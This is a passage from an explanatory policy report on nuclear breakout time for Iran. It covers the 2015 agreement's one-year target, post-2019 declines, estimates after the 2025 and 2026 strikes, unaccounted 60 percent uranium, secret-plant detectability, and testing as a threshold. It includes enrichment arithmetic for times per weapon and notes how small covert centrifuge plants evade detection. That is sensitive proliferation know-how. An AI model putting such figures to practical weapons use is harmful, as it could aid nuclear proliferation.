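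Expressing the target as a length of time let negotiators trade centrifuges against uranium, which have no other common unit. Iran could keep more centrifuges if it gave up more uranium, and both sides could test an offer against the same target. The Wisconsin Project estimated that each first-generation centrifuge produces 0.79 SWU a year. At that rate, a one-year breakout time allows nearly 6,000 centrifuges if Iran holds no enriched uranium, about 5,000 if it holds 300 kg of low-enriched uranium gas, and only about 2,200 if it holds as much of that gas as it can use. The agreement's limits of 5,060 centrifuges and 300 kg are close to the middle case.

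The one-year figure assumed that Iran would use its declared plants, so it didn't cover secret production. It was also temporary, because the limits on centrifuges and uranium were due to start expiring in January 2026. Breakout time would then have begun to fall even if Iran had kept every promise.

### From a year to a week

President Trump announced in May 2018 that the United States was leaving the agreement. Iran began to exceed the agreement's limits in July 2019 and started enriching uranium to 60 percent in April 2021. By March 2022 a State Department official was estimating the breakout time at as little as one week.

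The higher enrichment level can explain nearly all of that fall. With enough uranium enriched to 60 percent, even the 5,060 old centrifuges that the agreement allowed could have made the material for one weapon in about nine days, not counting set-up time. Iran had also installed more and better centrifuges, which shortened the time further.

At that point the United States and Iran were negotiating over a return to the agreement. The original limits would have lengthened breakout time again, but State Department officials expected it to be less than a year. Iran could have shipped out its uranium and stored its centrifuges, but its engineers would still have known how to run the newer models. Eric Brewer, the former intelligence analyst, wrote in 2021 that without this experience Iran would probably have used less efficient machines for a breakout. Analysts now had to assume that Iran would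 reinstall faster centrifuges, even though the limits would have been the same.

Albright and Burkhard's breakout estimate for the original agreement had already fallen by at least a third when it included stored IR-2m centrifuges, a more advanced model. Stored centrifuges would have been a bigger problem under a revived agreement, because inspectors had no access to Iran's centrifuge workshops after February 2021 and would have struggled to establish how many advanced centrifuges there were to store.

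The Institute for Science and International Security estimated in September 2023 that Iran needed 12 days to make the material for one weapon, as Bernard reported in *Iran Could Have Nuclear Weapon in Just 12 Days* (2023). The State Department's figure from 18 months before was shorter, but the two organisations made separate calculations, and the institute's method allows for set-up time and the inefficiency of real plants. The difference therefore doesn't show that Iran had become less capable. The institute's own estimates fell to 12 days from an earlier "worst-case" figure of one month, reported in JNS's *Iran a month away from creating nuclear bomb*.

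In 2023 Iran slowed its production of highly enriched uranium and diluted some of its stock. That had little effect on breakout time, which covers only the first weapon. About 42 kg of 60 percent uranium is enough for one significant quantity, and Iran's stock was three times that in November 2023, more than six times by February 2025 and ten times by June 2025. Over the same period, published breakout times fell only from 12 days to "probably less than one week", the Defense Intelligence Agency's figure for May 2025. Once Iran had enough uranium for one bomb, breakout time was no longer a good measure of how fast its programme was growing.

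### Why "a week" and "a year" can both be right

The headlines on both of those news stories presented a breakout time as the time needed to build a bomb. The same confusion makes the June 2025 attacks look more effective than they were. Before the attacks, people often heard that Iran was a week away, and afterwards that it was up to a year away, but the first figure was the time to produce enough material for a bomb and the second was the time to build a finished weapon.

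Earlier estimates of the time to a device changed separately from estimates of breakout time. In April 2022, when the breakout time was already down to a week, the State Department still thought Iran would need about a year for weaponization. In March 2023 General Milley, then the most senior US military officer, told Congress that Iran would need "several months to produce an actual nuclear weapon", but he didn't explain his assumptions. By June 2025 US intelligence agencies estimated that Iran would need three to six months for both the material and the bomb, according to sources cited in Reuters' *War fails to cripple Iran's nuclear capability* (2026).

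Part of that fall may reflect work Iran was doing. *Disruption or Dismantlement*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), collects reports about it. By March 2024, American and Israeli sources had reportedly found Iran running new computer models and experiments, including tests that set off explosives at several points at once, as an implosion weapon requires. US intelligence also dropped its standard statement that Iran was not undertaking the key activities needed for a testable device. But officials may also have had a simpler weapon in mind in 2025 than in 2022, which their public statements don't rule out.

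After the June 2025 attacks, US intelligence raised its estimate to between nine months and a year, from an earlier three to six months. The attacks therefore added between three and nine months, a substantial delay but much shorter than the apparent change from a week to a year.

Reuters reported in May 2026 that the estimate had not changed, even though the United States and Israel had fought a second war against Iran. Its three sources attributed this partly to the choice of targets. The new campaign, which began on 28 February, concentrated on conventional forces, although Israel hit several important nuclear facilities. Iran's known enrichment plants were already wrecked, and its uranium enriched to 60 percent was still unaccounted for. Reuters concluded that delaying Iran further might require destroying or removing that uranium.

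The Institute for Science and International Security gave a different impression that same week. It found that the strikes had seriously set back Iran's ability to build a weapon by badly damaging facilities and killing important personnel, according to *US, Israel Cripple Iran's Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows* (Vilches Arguello, 2026). Both assessments could be right, because damage lengthens the total time only if it delays the slowest part of the work. Suppose Iran needs nine months to recover and enrich its uranium, and can build the rest of the weapon in four months while it does so. If an attack doubles those four months to eight, Iran still needs nine months in all.

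It is hard to know how much to trust the US estimate, because the sources were anonymous and gave a range without the reasoning behind it. The Congressional Research Service wrote in October 2026 that the current assessed timeline for weaponization was unclear.

### An estimate without inputs

The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (September 2025) had no breakout estimate, for the first time in more than 15 years. The institute judged that the attacks had destroyed or disabled all of Iran's almost 22,000 installed centrifuges and left no identifiable way to make weapons-grade uranium in its centrifuge plants. Any estimate would have required "unsubstantiated speculation" about which other centrifuges still existed and worked, and which stocks of uranium Iran could use.

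This was a sensible decision, because an average breakout time wouldn't describe either of two possible cases. If Iran has no working centrifuges, it can't break out until it builds some, but if it has a few hundred in storage, its breakout time could be a couple of months.

The institute also pointed out that Iran could use its 60 percent enriched uranium in a weapon without enriching it further. It estimated that 40 kg would be enough for an implosion weapon and 80 kg for the simpler gun type. A state that accepted a heavier or less powerful weapon would need no centrifuges, and its time to a device would depend on how fast it could recover the uranium, turn it into metal and build the weapon.

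CSIS did publish figures soon after the attacks, while warning that any technical estimate would be "highly speculative". It described two scenarios:

- **Iran can reach all its enriched uranium.** It takes about six weeks to install nine cascades of IR-6 centrifuges, one of its most advanced models, and then five to ten days to enrich enough for one weapon. CSIS puts the total at roughly one to three months.
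- **The uranium at 20 and 60 percent is destroyed or buried.** Iran has to start again from uranium at 2 to 5 percent, which takes 15 to 20 cascades. CSIS puts the total at 6 to 12 months or more.

The second total looks too low. CSIS allows six months to a year to rebuild enrichment capacity, 10 to 12 weeks to set up the cascades, and one to two months to enrich the uranium. Those steps take nine to 17 months if done one after another, so Iran would have to overlap them to finish in six months.

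In both scenarios Iran has thousands of undeclared centrifuges, so the breakout times differ almost entirely because of the uranium. Both times would be far too short if those centrifuges didn't exist.

### The missing uranium

The most widely quoted number about Iran's programme is 440.9 kg, its stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 2026) explains that this is an estimate for 13 June 2025, the day the attacks began. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg, and the agency estimated the rest from what Iran had told it and from the plants' past operating records. The IAEA says it can't provide any information on the current size, composition or whereabouts of the enriched uranium, though news stories still give 440.9 kg as Iran's present stock.

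The agency's guidelines call for a monthly check on such material, as Stephanie Liechtenstein reported for the Associated Press in *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). By November 2026 inspectors had gone 17 months without making one.

Estimates differ on where the uranium is. According to Reuters, the IAEA believed that about half of it was in a tunnel complex at Isfahan, in central Iran. The Institute for Science and International Security suggested that between 265 and 287 kg might be at Isfahan and up to 80 kg at the Fordow plant, with the rest at Natanz, according to Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026). On those figures, Natanz would have at least 74 kg. Each of the three sites could hold enough for a weapon, so sealing off Isfahan alone would still leave enough elsewhere.

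Whether Iran can reach the material matters as much as where it is. Abbas Araghchi, Iran's foreign minister, said in March 2026 that the uranium was "under the rubble" and that Iran had no plan to recover it. Ynet reported that US intelligence agencies believed Iranian personnel could still reach the Isfahan stock through a narrow access point. Most of the uranium is in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks, so workers could carry it out without heavy transport. In February 2026 the IAEA asked to inspect the site after seeing regular vehicle traffic around the tunnel entrance in commercial satellite images, but Iran refused.

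Workers could have been clearing debris or reinforcing the entrance, so the traffic doesn't show that anyone moved uranium. Ynet reports that the site is under constant surveillance, which makes a large, unnoticed removal less likely, although one weapon's worth of uranium would fill only a few of those cylinders.

When the attacks began, Iran also had 184.1 kg of uranium enriched to up to 20 percent and 6,024.4 kg enriched to up to 5 percent. By the arithmetic used for the agreement, the 20 percent stock could supply about one weapon and the 5 percent stock eight or more. These stocks matter most if Iran has lost its 60 percent uranium, but Iran would then need a much bigger enrichment plant.

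### Centrifuges and new sites

Even less is known about the centrifuges. Since February 2021, the IAEA has had no access to the workshops where Iran makes, assembles and tests them, so it can't say how many there are. Until June 2025, inspectors could count the machines installed in declared plants, but not any that Iran made and stored elsewhere.

Two cascades of about 170 IR-2m centrifuges each could turn 60 percent enriched uranium into enough weapons-grade material for one bomb in about five weeks under ideal conditions, not counting set-up time. Those 340 machines are less than 2 percent of those the attacks destroyed or disabled, so an intelligence agency could be right about 98 percent of Iran's centrifuges and still be wrong about whether Iran can break out.

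Some evidence suggests that Iran does have spare centrifuges. Ben-Yishai's *Why the US and Israel have not struck Iran's Pickaxe Mountain* (2026) reports that Western intelligence agencies have tracked centrifuges moving into Pickaxe Mountain, a deeply buried site near Natanz, since autumn 2025. In September 2026, US officials assessed that Iran planned to use the site to shelter its nuclear programme, according to a CNN story relayed in Israel National News' *US Assessment* (2026). However, storing centrifuges there is not the same as running them, and Ben-Yishai notes that an attack on the site would require proof of nuclear activity.

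The second possible site is a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran declared to the IAEA on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day and they have never seen the plant. The Institute for Science and International Security thinks it is inside the mountain complex at Isfahan and that Iran had probably not installed any centrifuges there before the attacks. If that is right, the plant adds nothing to Iran's enrichment capacity yet, but it would be close to the largest known store of 60 percent uranium.

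Some of the uranium may also be outside Isfahan, Fordow and the main Natanz plant. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2026) lists Pickaxe Mountain and a tunnel that Iran built at Natanz in 2007 as possible locations. In 2025, the institute had seen no sign that Iran had moved any of its stock from its three main nuclear sites.

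### American and Israeli assessments

American and Israeli intelligence agencies share much of their information about Iran but have often drawn different conclusions from it. Before the June 2025 attacks, both thought Iran could enrich uranium to weapons grade very quickly. The American agencies estimated that Iran would need one to two weeks to produce the material and at least three months to assemble a deliverable weapon. Mossad thought Iran could build a crude device in 15 days.

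CSIS attributes the gap to different end points, since a crude device takes less work than a weapon small and reliable enough for a missile. That probably explains only part of the gap. According to a separate US assessment, Iran was up to three years away from a weapon it could deliver to a target of its choosing, so the estimates measured in months were presumably for something simpler. If so, the two countries also disagreed about how much of the work Iran had already done. A 15-day total leaves almost no time for weaponization after the uranium is ready, so it makes sense only if Iran had already prepared most of the other parts or could finish them while enriching.

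US analysts also wanted more conclusive evidence that Iran was building a weapon, while Israeli intelligence, which had failed to foresee the Hamas attack of October 2023, put more weight on early warning. An agency that worries more about missing a bomb than about raising a false alarm tends to give a shorter estimate.

After the attacks, the positions were nearly reversed. A leaked early report from the Defense Intelligence Agency found that the attacks had set Iran back by only months and that some centrifuges had survived, though the agency had low confidence in this. The emerging Israeli assessment was that the above-ground facilities at Natanz were "completely destroyed", Fordow was badly damaged, and the uranium was still in place but buried. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, was closer to Israel's view on the centrifuges, thinking it "extremely unlikely" that any at the three sites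 had survived. He was less sure about the uranium. Iran's foreign minister had told him on the first day of the attacks about "special measures to protect nuclear material", which Grossi took to mean that Iran had moved it.

Different sources of information may explain some of the disagreement. Mossad reportedly had agents on the ground, while the Americans and the IAEA may have relied more on satellite images and seismic data. CSIS also suggests that the United States and Israel made different assumptions about what Iran would do next. US agencies seemed to expect it to repair the bombed sites, while Mossad reportedly expected it to abandon them and start again elsewhere. An estimate of the delay depends on how badly the old buildings are damaged if Iran repairs them, and on how much equipment and uranium it can bring to a new site if it starts again.

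Politics may also have influenced the estimates. A short breakout estimate supported Israel's case for attacking, and a favourable damage assessment supported its claim of success. The same pressure existed in Washington, where the White House said that the 2025 attacks had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities, but US intelligence agencies still estimated that Iran could build a weapon within a year. These statements conflict less than they seem to, because the White House was describing damage to facilities, while the agencies were estimating how long Iran would need to build a weapon.

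Israel's public position has since changed again. In September 2026 Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said that Iran was trying to rebuild its nuclear weapons capability, according to Ynet's *Netanyahu* (2026). Such statements are hard for outsiders to test. When Iran barred inspectors in 2025, Chatham House's *The IAEA and Iran reached an agreement on inspections* (2025) warned that diplomacy would have to rely on each country's own intelligence instead of starting from agreed facts. In 2015 negotiators could argue about how much a centrifuge produced, but they had the inspectors' count of Iran's centrifuges.

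### The position in late 2026

In June 2026 Iran and the United States signed a memorandum in which Iran reaffirmed that it would not acquire or develop nuclear weapons. Officials from both countries have said that Iran did not resume enriching uranium in 2026, but the IAEA can't confirm this. Its inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites by November 2025, according to the IAEA (2025), but they stopped work when the second war began. Between then and mid-November 2026, they inspected only the Bushehr nuclear power station, which runs on Russian fuel.

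On 13 November the IAEA told its member states that it was "increasingly concerned" about the uninspected plant at Isfahan. It still didn't know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Liechtenstein reported that earlier in the month Iran had told the agency it could not discuss inspections while President Trump was threatening to attack its nuclear facilities again. Iran also objected to an American offer of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme, and stressed that the IAEA had to keep what it learned confidential.

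Six days later, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" at an IAEA board meeting, as Murphy reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026). CBS News reported in *U.S. and Israel considering new assault on Iran, sources say* (2026) that Israel wanted another joint operation against Iran, and that it was unclear whether Trump would agree. Israel National News reported in *Israel tracking Iranian push to rebuild missile arsenal* (2026) that Israeli officials also worried that Iran was moving military and nuclear infrastructure underground.

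The threat of attack and the lack of inspections reinforce each other. Iran says it won't readmit inspectors while it is under threat, and without inspectors its adversaries have to plan for the possibility that it has kept both its uranium and some centrifuges. Its breakout time could be a month or two if it has kept both, or well over a year if it has lost access to the uranium and has few working centrifuges.

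The IAEA says it is ready to return at short notice. Inspectors could then resolve much of the uncertainty about Iran's uranium by weighing and sampling whatever Iran showed them. The centrifuges would be harder to account for. The agency has said it will never be able to restore its record of how many Iran made after monitoring stopped, so any future breakout estimate will have to include a guess about centrifuges that inspectors have never seen.

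## What does breakout time leave out?

Breakout time leaves out the work of turning uranium into a weapon, any secret plants, the time other governments need to notice and respond, and whether a state would settle for one bomb. Ignoring weaponization makes a state look closer to a bomb than it is, while ignoring secret plants and slow detection makes other governments look safer than they are. Defenders of the measure have a reply to each omission, but some replies are much better than others.

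### Building the rest of the weapon

Breakout time covers only the period until a state has enough weapons-grade uranium for a weapon. The United States estimated in 2015, and again in April 2022, that the remaining steps would take Iran about a year. In March 2023, General Milley said they would take several months. The State Department official who gave the 2022 figure told the Congressional Research Service that it allowed for gaps in Iran's knowledge and reflected the "fastest reasonable path to overcome them". Such US estimates are for an implosion device ready for a test explosion, which is easier to build than a missile warhead. IAEA reports indicate that Iran still lacks a workable design and a suitable detonation system, and it may have too little experience of making uranium metal.

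How much this adds to breakout time depends on the order of the work. A state can design the weapon, test the explosives and practise its metalwork on natural uranium before it has any weapons-grade material. Only the last steps, making and fitting the real core, have to wait. If the state prepares while it enriches, then:

time to a device = the longer of breakout time and preparation time + time for the last steps

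Suppose preparation takes 11 months and the last steps take one month. The time to a device, counted from the day enrichment to weapons grade begins, would be:

| Breakout time | Enrichment first, then preparation | Both at once | Preparation already finished in secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 24 months | 13 months | 13 months |
| 3 months | 15 months | 12 months | 4 months |
| 1 week | 12 months | 12 months | 5 weeks |

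US intelligence assumed in 2015 that Iran could produce weapons-grade uranium and build the rest of the bomb at the same time. Under that assumption, cutting breakout time from three months to a week would not give Iran a bomb any sooner, because building the rest takes longer than three months.

The best argument for breakout time is that outsiders may not know whether a state has already designed a weapon, since the work takes computers and a few laboratories. If it has, enrichment is most of what remains. A cautious government might therefore plan around breakout time even if it thinks the state is probably a year from a bomb.

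The Institute for Science and International Security's *Response to Bulletin Iran article*, a reply to a piece in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, considers a worst case in which Iran secretly works on weaponization for four months before it makes any weapons-grade uranium. The institute argues that even then, finishing a device after the uranium was ready would take long enough for Israel to attack, and that the device would be too crude for a missile.

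Breakout time is estimated from centrifuges and uranium, so it also leaves out the loss of skilled people. Israel has killed several of Iran's leading nuclear scientists, and the institute's head, David Albright, told Reuters that "know-how certainly can be destroyed", according to the Miami Herald's *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say*. Albright thinks the killings make it much less certain that an Iranian bomb would work as intended.

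### Secret plants

According to the Congressional Research Service, the one-year figure in the 2015 agreement covered only declared plants, although the US government had judged that Iran was more likely to use secret ones. The service says it is unclear whether the government still thinks so. Neither the United States nor the IAEA has publicly described evidence that Iran is producing weapons material in secret.

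Small centrifuge plants are hard to find because they give off little heat or gas. Wood and colleagues put the power use of a typical plant at about 160 watts per square metre, similar to a building used for catering, so infrared cameras can't pick it out. The older gaseous-diffusion plants, which pushed uranium gas through porous barriers with huge compressors, used about 10,000 watts per square metre. Most of the pipes in a centrifuge plant are below atmospheric pressure, so a leak mainly lets air in rather than gas out. Instruments can detect the gas that does escape from at most a few kilometres away, so they are little help in finding a plant whose location is unknown.

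A small centrifuge plant doesn't stand out either. *Electromagnetic Radiation Emitted from a Small Centrifuge Plant* describes a plant of about 500 square metres, roughly the size of two tennis courts, that would draw about 200 kilowatts and be very hard to spot in satellite images. In a passage quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025), the physicist R. Scott Kemp estimates that a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant that supplies enough uranium for one bomb a year. It would fit in a school cafeteria, run on a single diesel generator and might have cost as little as $20 million in 2014. By comparison, the wartime diffusion plant at Oak Ridge employed some 12,000 people and covered 44 acres.

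*The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) concludes that nearly all states could build basic centrifuges without foreign help, citing the history of centrifuge development in 20 countries and once-secret American and British studies. If that is right, a country with no enrichment plant, and therefore no breakout time to calculate, may still have a route to a bomb. However, a country that can build a centrifuge may not be able to run a thousand of them reliably, and foreign governments helped most of the countries that have built enrichment or reprocessing plants.

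Iran's history supports both sides. Wood and colleagues recount that Iran had kept its programme secret for more than 15 years when outside groups revealed it in August 2002. But its two centrifuge plants were still under construction at that point and could not yet produce anything.

Both before and after the agreement took effect, American and IAEA officials said they were confident they would detect a breakout at declared or secret sites. But the conference paper *The gas centrifuge and the nonproliferation of nuclear weapons* (2006) calls secret plants "virtually impossible to detect with technical intelligence tools", which suggests that the officials' confidence rests largely on spies, defectors and intercepted purchases. Outsiders can't check how reliable those sources are.

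The plants that convert uranium into the gas that centrifuges use may be an easier target for detection. Kemp (2008), in *Initial Analysis of the Detectability of UO2F2 Aerosols*, proposes looking for them because they may release particles that air sampling could detect. This would work against a state that starts from ore, but not against one that takes gas from its declared stock.

The choice of starting material also determines how long a state would have to keep the secret. The table below uses the enrichment work already calculated for one significant quantity and assumes a hidden plant that can do 1,000 SWU a year, the capacity of about 280 of Iran's IR-2m centrifuges. It ignores set-up time and inefficiency.

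| What the hidden plant starts with | Work needed | Time for one weapon's material |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 4,734 SWU | 4.7 years |
| Ample uranium at 3.67% | 1,758 SWU | 21 months |
| Ample uranium at 19.75% | 492 SWU | 6 months |
| Ample uranium at 60% | 122 SWU | 6 weeks |

The agreement's limits therefore helped against secret plants too, even though the one-year figure didn't account for such plants. If Iran had diverted all 300 kg of low-enriched gas it was allowed to keep, this hidden plant would still have needed nearly four years, and inspectors would have noticed the missing gas almost at once. A larger plant would be faster but harder to hide. Since June 2025 nobody has been checking Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent, so Iran has been in a much better position to use a hidden plant.

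### Time to notice and time to act

IAEA inspections don't physically stop a state from making weapons material. They are meant to detect it early enough for other governments to intervene. The time that matters to those governments is shorter than breakout time:

time to spare = breakout time − delay in noticing − time needed to act

Suppose outsiders take three weeks to notice and confirm a breakout. An air strike then takes two weeks to agree on and carry out, while sanctions and negotiations take six months to have any effect.

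| Breakout time | Left after noticing | To spare with an air strike | To spare with sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 weeks | 49 weeks | 47 weeks | 23 weeks |
| 26 weeks | 23 weeks | 21 weeks | 3 weeks too late |
| 13 weeks | 10 weeks | 8 weeks | 16 weeks too late |
| 1 week | 2 weeks too late | 4 weeks too late | 28 weeks too late |

Crisis Group, an organisation that works to prevent wars, argued that the United States could launch air strikes within days, so there was little practical difference between six, 12 and 24 months of breakout time. The table supports this for air strikes, but a government that wants to try sanctions first has good reason to prefer a year to six months.

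If outsiders detect a breakout after one day instead of three weeks, they gain 20 days to respond, the same as if breakout time were 20 days longer. The Institute for Science and International Security thought that inspectors would detect a diversion of Iran's uranium within a few weeks at worst, and perhaps on the same day.

Whether inspectors detect a one-week breakout before it is finished depends largely on when they visit. If they visit every 30 days and a state starts at a random moment, the chance of a visit during that week is about 23 percent. A state that starts just after a visit can finish three weeks before the next one.

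Continuous monitoring can close that gap. Goldston, Walker and Glaser (2016), in *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, describe instruments fixed to a plant's pipes that measure the enrichment of the gas inside, and others that weigh the cylinders of uranium going in and out. An operator could evade these instruments by claiming that part of the plant was closed for maintenance, so the paper also suggests adding seals, cameras and detectors for the hydrogen fluoride that forms when someone cuts into a pipe. Each instrument would only need to report about every six hours whether things looked normal.

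After an alarm, inspectors could demand entry to the centrifuge halls at two hours' notice. If the operator refused or the inspectors found evidence of misuse, the head of the IAEA could call a meeting of its governing board within hours. Goldston and his co-authors stress that false alarms would have to be extremely rare, because a system that often sent inspectors out for nothing would lose credibility.

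Noticing a breakout also depends partly on judgement. CSIS found that, before the June 2025 attacks, American and Israeli analysts drew different conclusions from the same intelligence. A government that waits for proof has less time to respond to the same breakout than one that acts on suspicion.

Defenders of breakout time could fairly say that it was never meant to include any of this. Detection and response depend on other governments, and keeping them separate from breakout time makes it clear which part a policy would change. But it is a mistake to treat all of breakout time as warning time. Weaponization gives outsiders some extra time, but attacking an enrichment plant achieves much less once the uranium has left it.

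### Would a state risk everything for one bomb?

Breaking out from declared plants is very risky. The state would probably be detected and invite an attack, and it would gain only enough material for one weapon, which might not work. Testing that weapon would use it up, so a state that wants both a test and a usable bomb needs material for at least two. A state that wants to survive a first strike may need enough for several.

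Two states with the same breakout time can differ greatly on that longer measure. Suppose each has a plant with a capacity of 5,000 SWU a year. State A has 42 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent, just enough for one weapon, and would have to enrich natural uranium to make more. State B has 420 kg of the same material, enough for ten.

| Weapons' worth of material | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
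| 1 | 9 days | 9 days |
| 2 | 1 year | 18 days |
| 5 | 3.8 years | 6 weeks |
| 10 | 8.5 years | 3 months |

State A would be foolish to break out, since it would spend most of the next year with at most one bomb. State B could plausibly hope to have a small arsenal before its enemies agreed on a response. Iran was more like State A when it first had enough uranium enriched to 60 percent for one weapon. By June 2025 it was more like State B, but its published breakout time had hardly changed.

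An industrial plant could make enough material for a tenth weapon very soon after the first. Goldston and colleagues modelled a plant large enough to fuel about 30 power reactors. If its operator converted one eighth of the plant to making weapons-grade uranium and used the rest to supply reactor-grade feed, it could make enough for 17 weapons a month. That estimate allows for considerable inefficiency. In an ideal calculation, the whole plant could make enough for nine a day until its stock of reactor-grade uranium ran out. Preparing the plant and producing enough for the first weapon might take only days. Limiting the number of centrifuges can't lengthen that time much without closing the plant, so quick detection is the only practical protection.

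The type of weapon matters as well as the number. Ynet's *Iran’s Mojtaba Khamenei pursuing nuclear warhead, US intelligence says* (2026) reported in July that, according to US intelligence, Iran's new supreme leader wanted a warhead that would fit on a long-range missile. Iran's government says it has no intention of developing nuclear weapons. If the report is right, the time Iran needs to build a single crude device is the wrong measure of when it would have the weapon its leader wants.

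Crisis Group also argues that a state will not necessarily rush to build a bomb once its breakout time is short enough, and Iran's later record supports this. US officials estimated Iran's breakout time at about a week in March 2022, and more than three years later US intelligence still judged that Iran was not building a weapon.

One suspected bomb may still be enough to change how other countries behave. A government can't safely assume that its enemy has no weapon just because having only one would be unwise. The first weapon's worth of material also gives analysts a simple, common endpoint, whereas they would disagree about whether a useful arsenal means three bombs or ten. But they could easily publish the times for one, two and five weapons together, since they can calculate all of them the same way.

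### Uranium or a test?

Breakout time measures how soon a state could reach a significant quantity. Some analysts and politicians treat a state with a significant quantity as if it already had the bomb. In *When Does a State Become a “Nuclear Weapon State”?*, Hymans (2010) argues that this would be "highly counterproductive" and that a nuclear test is a better marker.

Outsiders often have to guess how much material a state has. US intelligence said for years that North Korea had one or two nuclear weapons, based on plutonium the country was thought to have produced before 1992. Hymans cites reports that documents North Korea handed over in 2008 show no plutonium leaving the reactor by 1992. That conflicts with the IAEA's 1992 analysis of samples, which pointed to plutonium separation in 1989, 1990 and 1991, so this part of the argument is uncertain.

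There is better evidence for the gap between having the material and having a weapon. North Korea's first nuclear test, in 2006, yielded no more than about a kiloton, the weakest first test by any country. Hymans concludes that North Korea was still not a nuclear weapon state after the test, even though it had the plutonium.

Hymans also worries about how other governments would react if a stock of uranium were enough to count as a nuclear power. Building a bomb has always been a momentous decision, and fear of the consequences has helped stop leaders from making it. Under the new standard, a country such as Japan, which already has far more material than it needs for a bomb, would count as a nuclear power without ever choosing to become one. Incompetent governments might also think that a little smuggled uranium would qualify them. This is conjecture, and Hymans accepts that the stricter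 standard could plausibly have the opposite effect and deter states from making the material at all.

A nuclear test is public and hard to dispute. It is also the legal standard, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1967. But Hymans doesn't treat a test as proof of a usable arsenal. After its 1998 tests, India needed at least another year to have a force it could rely on.

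Hymans and Gratias (2013), in *Iran and the Nuclear Threshold*, applied the argument to a then-current dispute over when to attack Iran. President Obama had said the United States would not accept an Iranian nuclear weapon. Prime Minister Netanyahu wanted to stop Iran earlier, and Israeli officials set the limit at 240 kg of uranium enriched to 20 percent, an amount that would have left Iran one or two months from a significant quantity. Hymans and Gratias reasoned that the earlier limit made sense only if Iran was likely to build a bomb without testing it, as Israel had.

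They thought this very unlikely. Israel had kept its arsenal secret with the help of strong state institutions, a tolerant American ally, no nuclear-armed rival nearby and excellent scientists with access to French test data. Iran had none of these. It also tended to show off new weapons, testing medium-range missiles and space rockets 35 times between 1998 and 2012. Israel apparently didn't fly a ballistic missile from its own territory until 1987, almost 20 years after it first deployed such missiles.

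The historical evidence for using a test as the marker is weaker than it looks. Hymans and Gratias count Israel as the only clear exception among ten nuclear-armed states. But the first five all tested before they deployed any weapons, so only the other five could be exceptions. Many scholars think two of those, South Africa and Pakistan, also had usable bombs before any known test of their own. Hymans and Gratias reply that South Africa probably secretly tested a weapon in 1979, and that Pakistan's leaders did not think they had a working weapon until 1998. If they are wrong about both, anyone waiting for a test would have missed three of the last five countries to get the bomb.

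Missile tests are also an imperfect guide to nuclear tests. A missile test uses up one of Iran's many missiles, while a nuclear test would use up a large part of a new arsenal and remove any doubt that the state had built a nuclear weapon. Iran has been bombed twice since the article appeared, which might make it more eager to prove that it has a deterrent, or more eager to hide its first weapon until it has several.

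The larger problem is that a test comes too late for anyone who wants to prevent a bomb. Albert Wohlstetter, whose team counted potential nuclear states in 1977, argued that a country within weeks, days or hours of being able to use a nuclear weapon effectively has one, because nobody would have time to respond. Robert Gates, a former US defence secretary, asked how anyone could verify that Iran had stopped just short of a weapon: "how do you tell that they have not assembled?" Inspectors can reliably follow the nuclear material, but not the later steps towards a weapon.

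North Korea's case also supports this side. According to Hymans and Gratias, it bluffed two American administrations for years with a bomb it probably didn't have. They see this as a reason not to credit a state with weapons it hasn't tested. But the bluff also suggests that a suspected bomb can bring some of the benefits of a real one, which is why other governments want to act before the suspicion arises.

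Wohlstetter's argument works better as a reason to watch uranium closely than as a way to decide who has the bomb. By November 2023 Iran had three times as much uranium enriched to 60 percent as it needed for a significant quantity. Anyone using that marker would have had to call Iran a nuclear weapon state. Yet it had no weapon in June 2025, and the head of the IAEA later said the agency had seen no sign of a systematic programme to build one. Hymans agrees that tracking and limiting fissile material may be an important way to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. A government can therefore treat a short breakout time as a warning without treating it as proof of a bomb, though it still has to decide how much risk justifies a war.

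### What negotiators need

American officials defended breakout time on narrower grounds. The State Department official who called it a useful metric in 2021 also described it to the Congressional Research Service as "a useful analytic framework to structure the negotiation of technical measures" on enrichment. Negotiators could use it that way to bargain over centrifuges and uranium even if it didn't show when Iran would have a bomb.

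The defence is convincing on those terms. An agreement can limit the number of centrifuges and the weight of a stockpile, and inspectors can check both. It is much harder to limit what physicists know or to verify that they have stopped working on a design. Anyone with the published figures can also recalculate breakout time and challenge an estimate, whereas outsiders had no way to check General Milley's estimate for weaponization.

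Negotiators may bargain over the part they can calculate and neglect the rest. Suppose one agreement gives a breakout time of six months and inspections good enough to detect cheating within a week. Another gives a breakout time of a year, but allows inspectors so little access that cheating would go unnoticed for eight months. Other governments would have about 25 weeks to respond under the first agreement but only about 17 under the second, even though its breakout time is twice as long.

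## How have predictions of the time to a bomb compared with what happened?

Countries that tried to build nuclear weapons have usually taken longer than engineers' forecasts implied, and seven of the 17 that clearly tried have never succeeded. US intelligence became quite good at predicting which countries would try, but that is a different skill from predicting how long they would take. Neither record is a direct test of breakout estimates, because almost all of those countries started without fissile material.

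### Seventeen attempts

Hymans (2013), in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, compared all the "dedicated" weapons projects, meaning those to which a country's top leaders had clearly committed themselves. All seven projects launched before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Only three of the ten launched since then succeeded, and they took about 17 years. The individual figures come from a chart in an earlier book, Hymans's *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*:

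| Start | Country | Years | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1942 | United States | 3 | Weapon |
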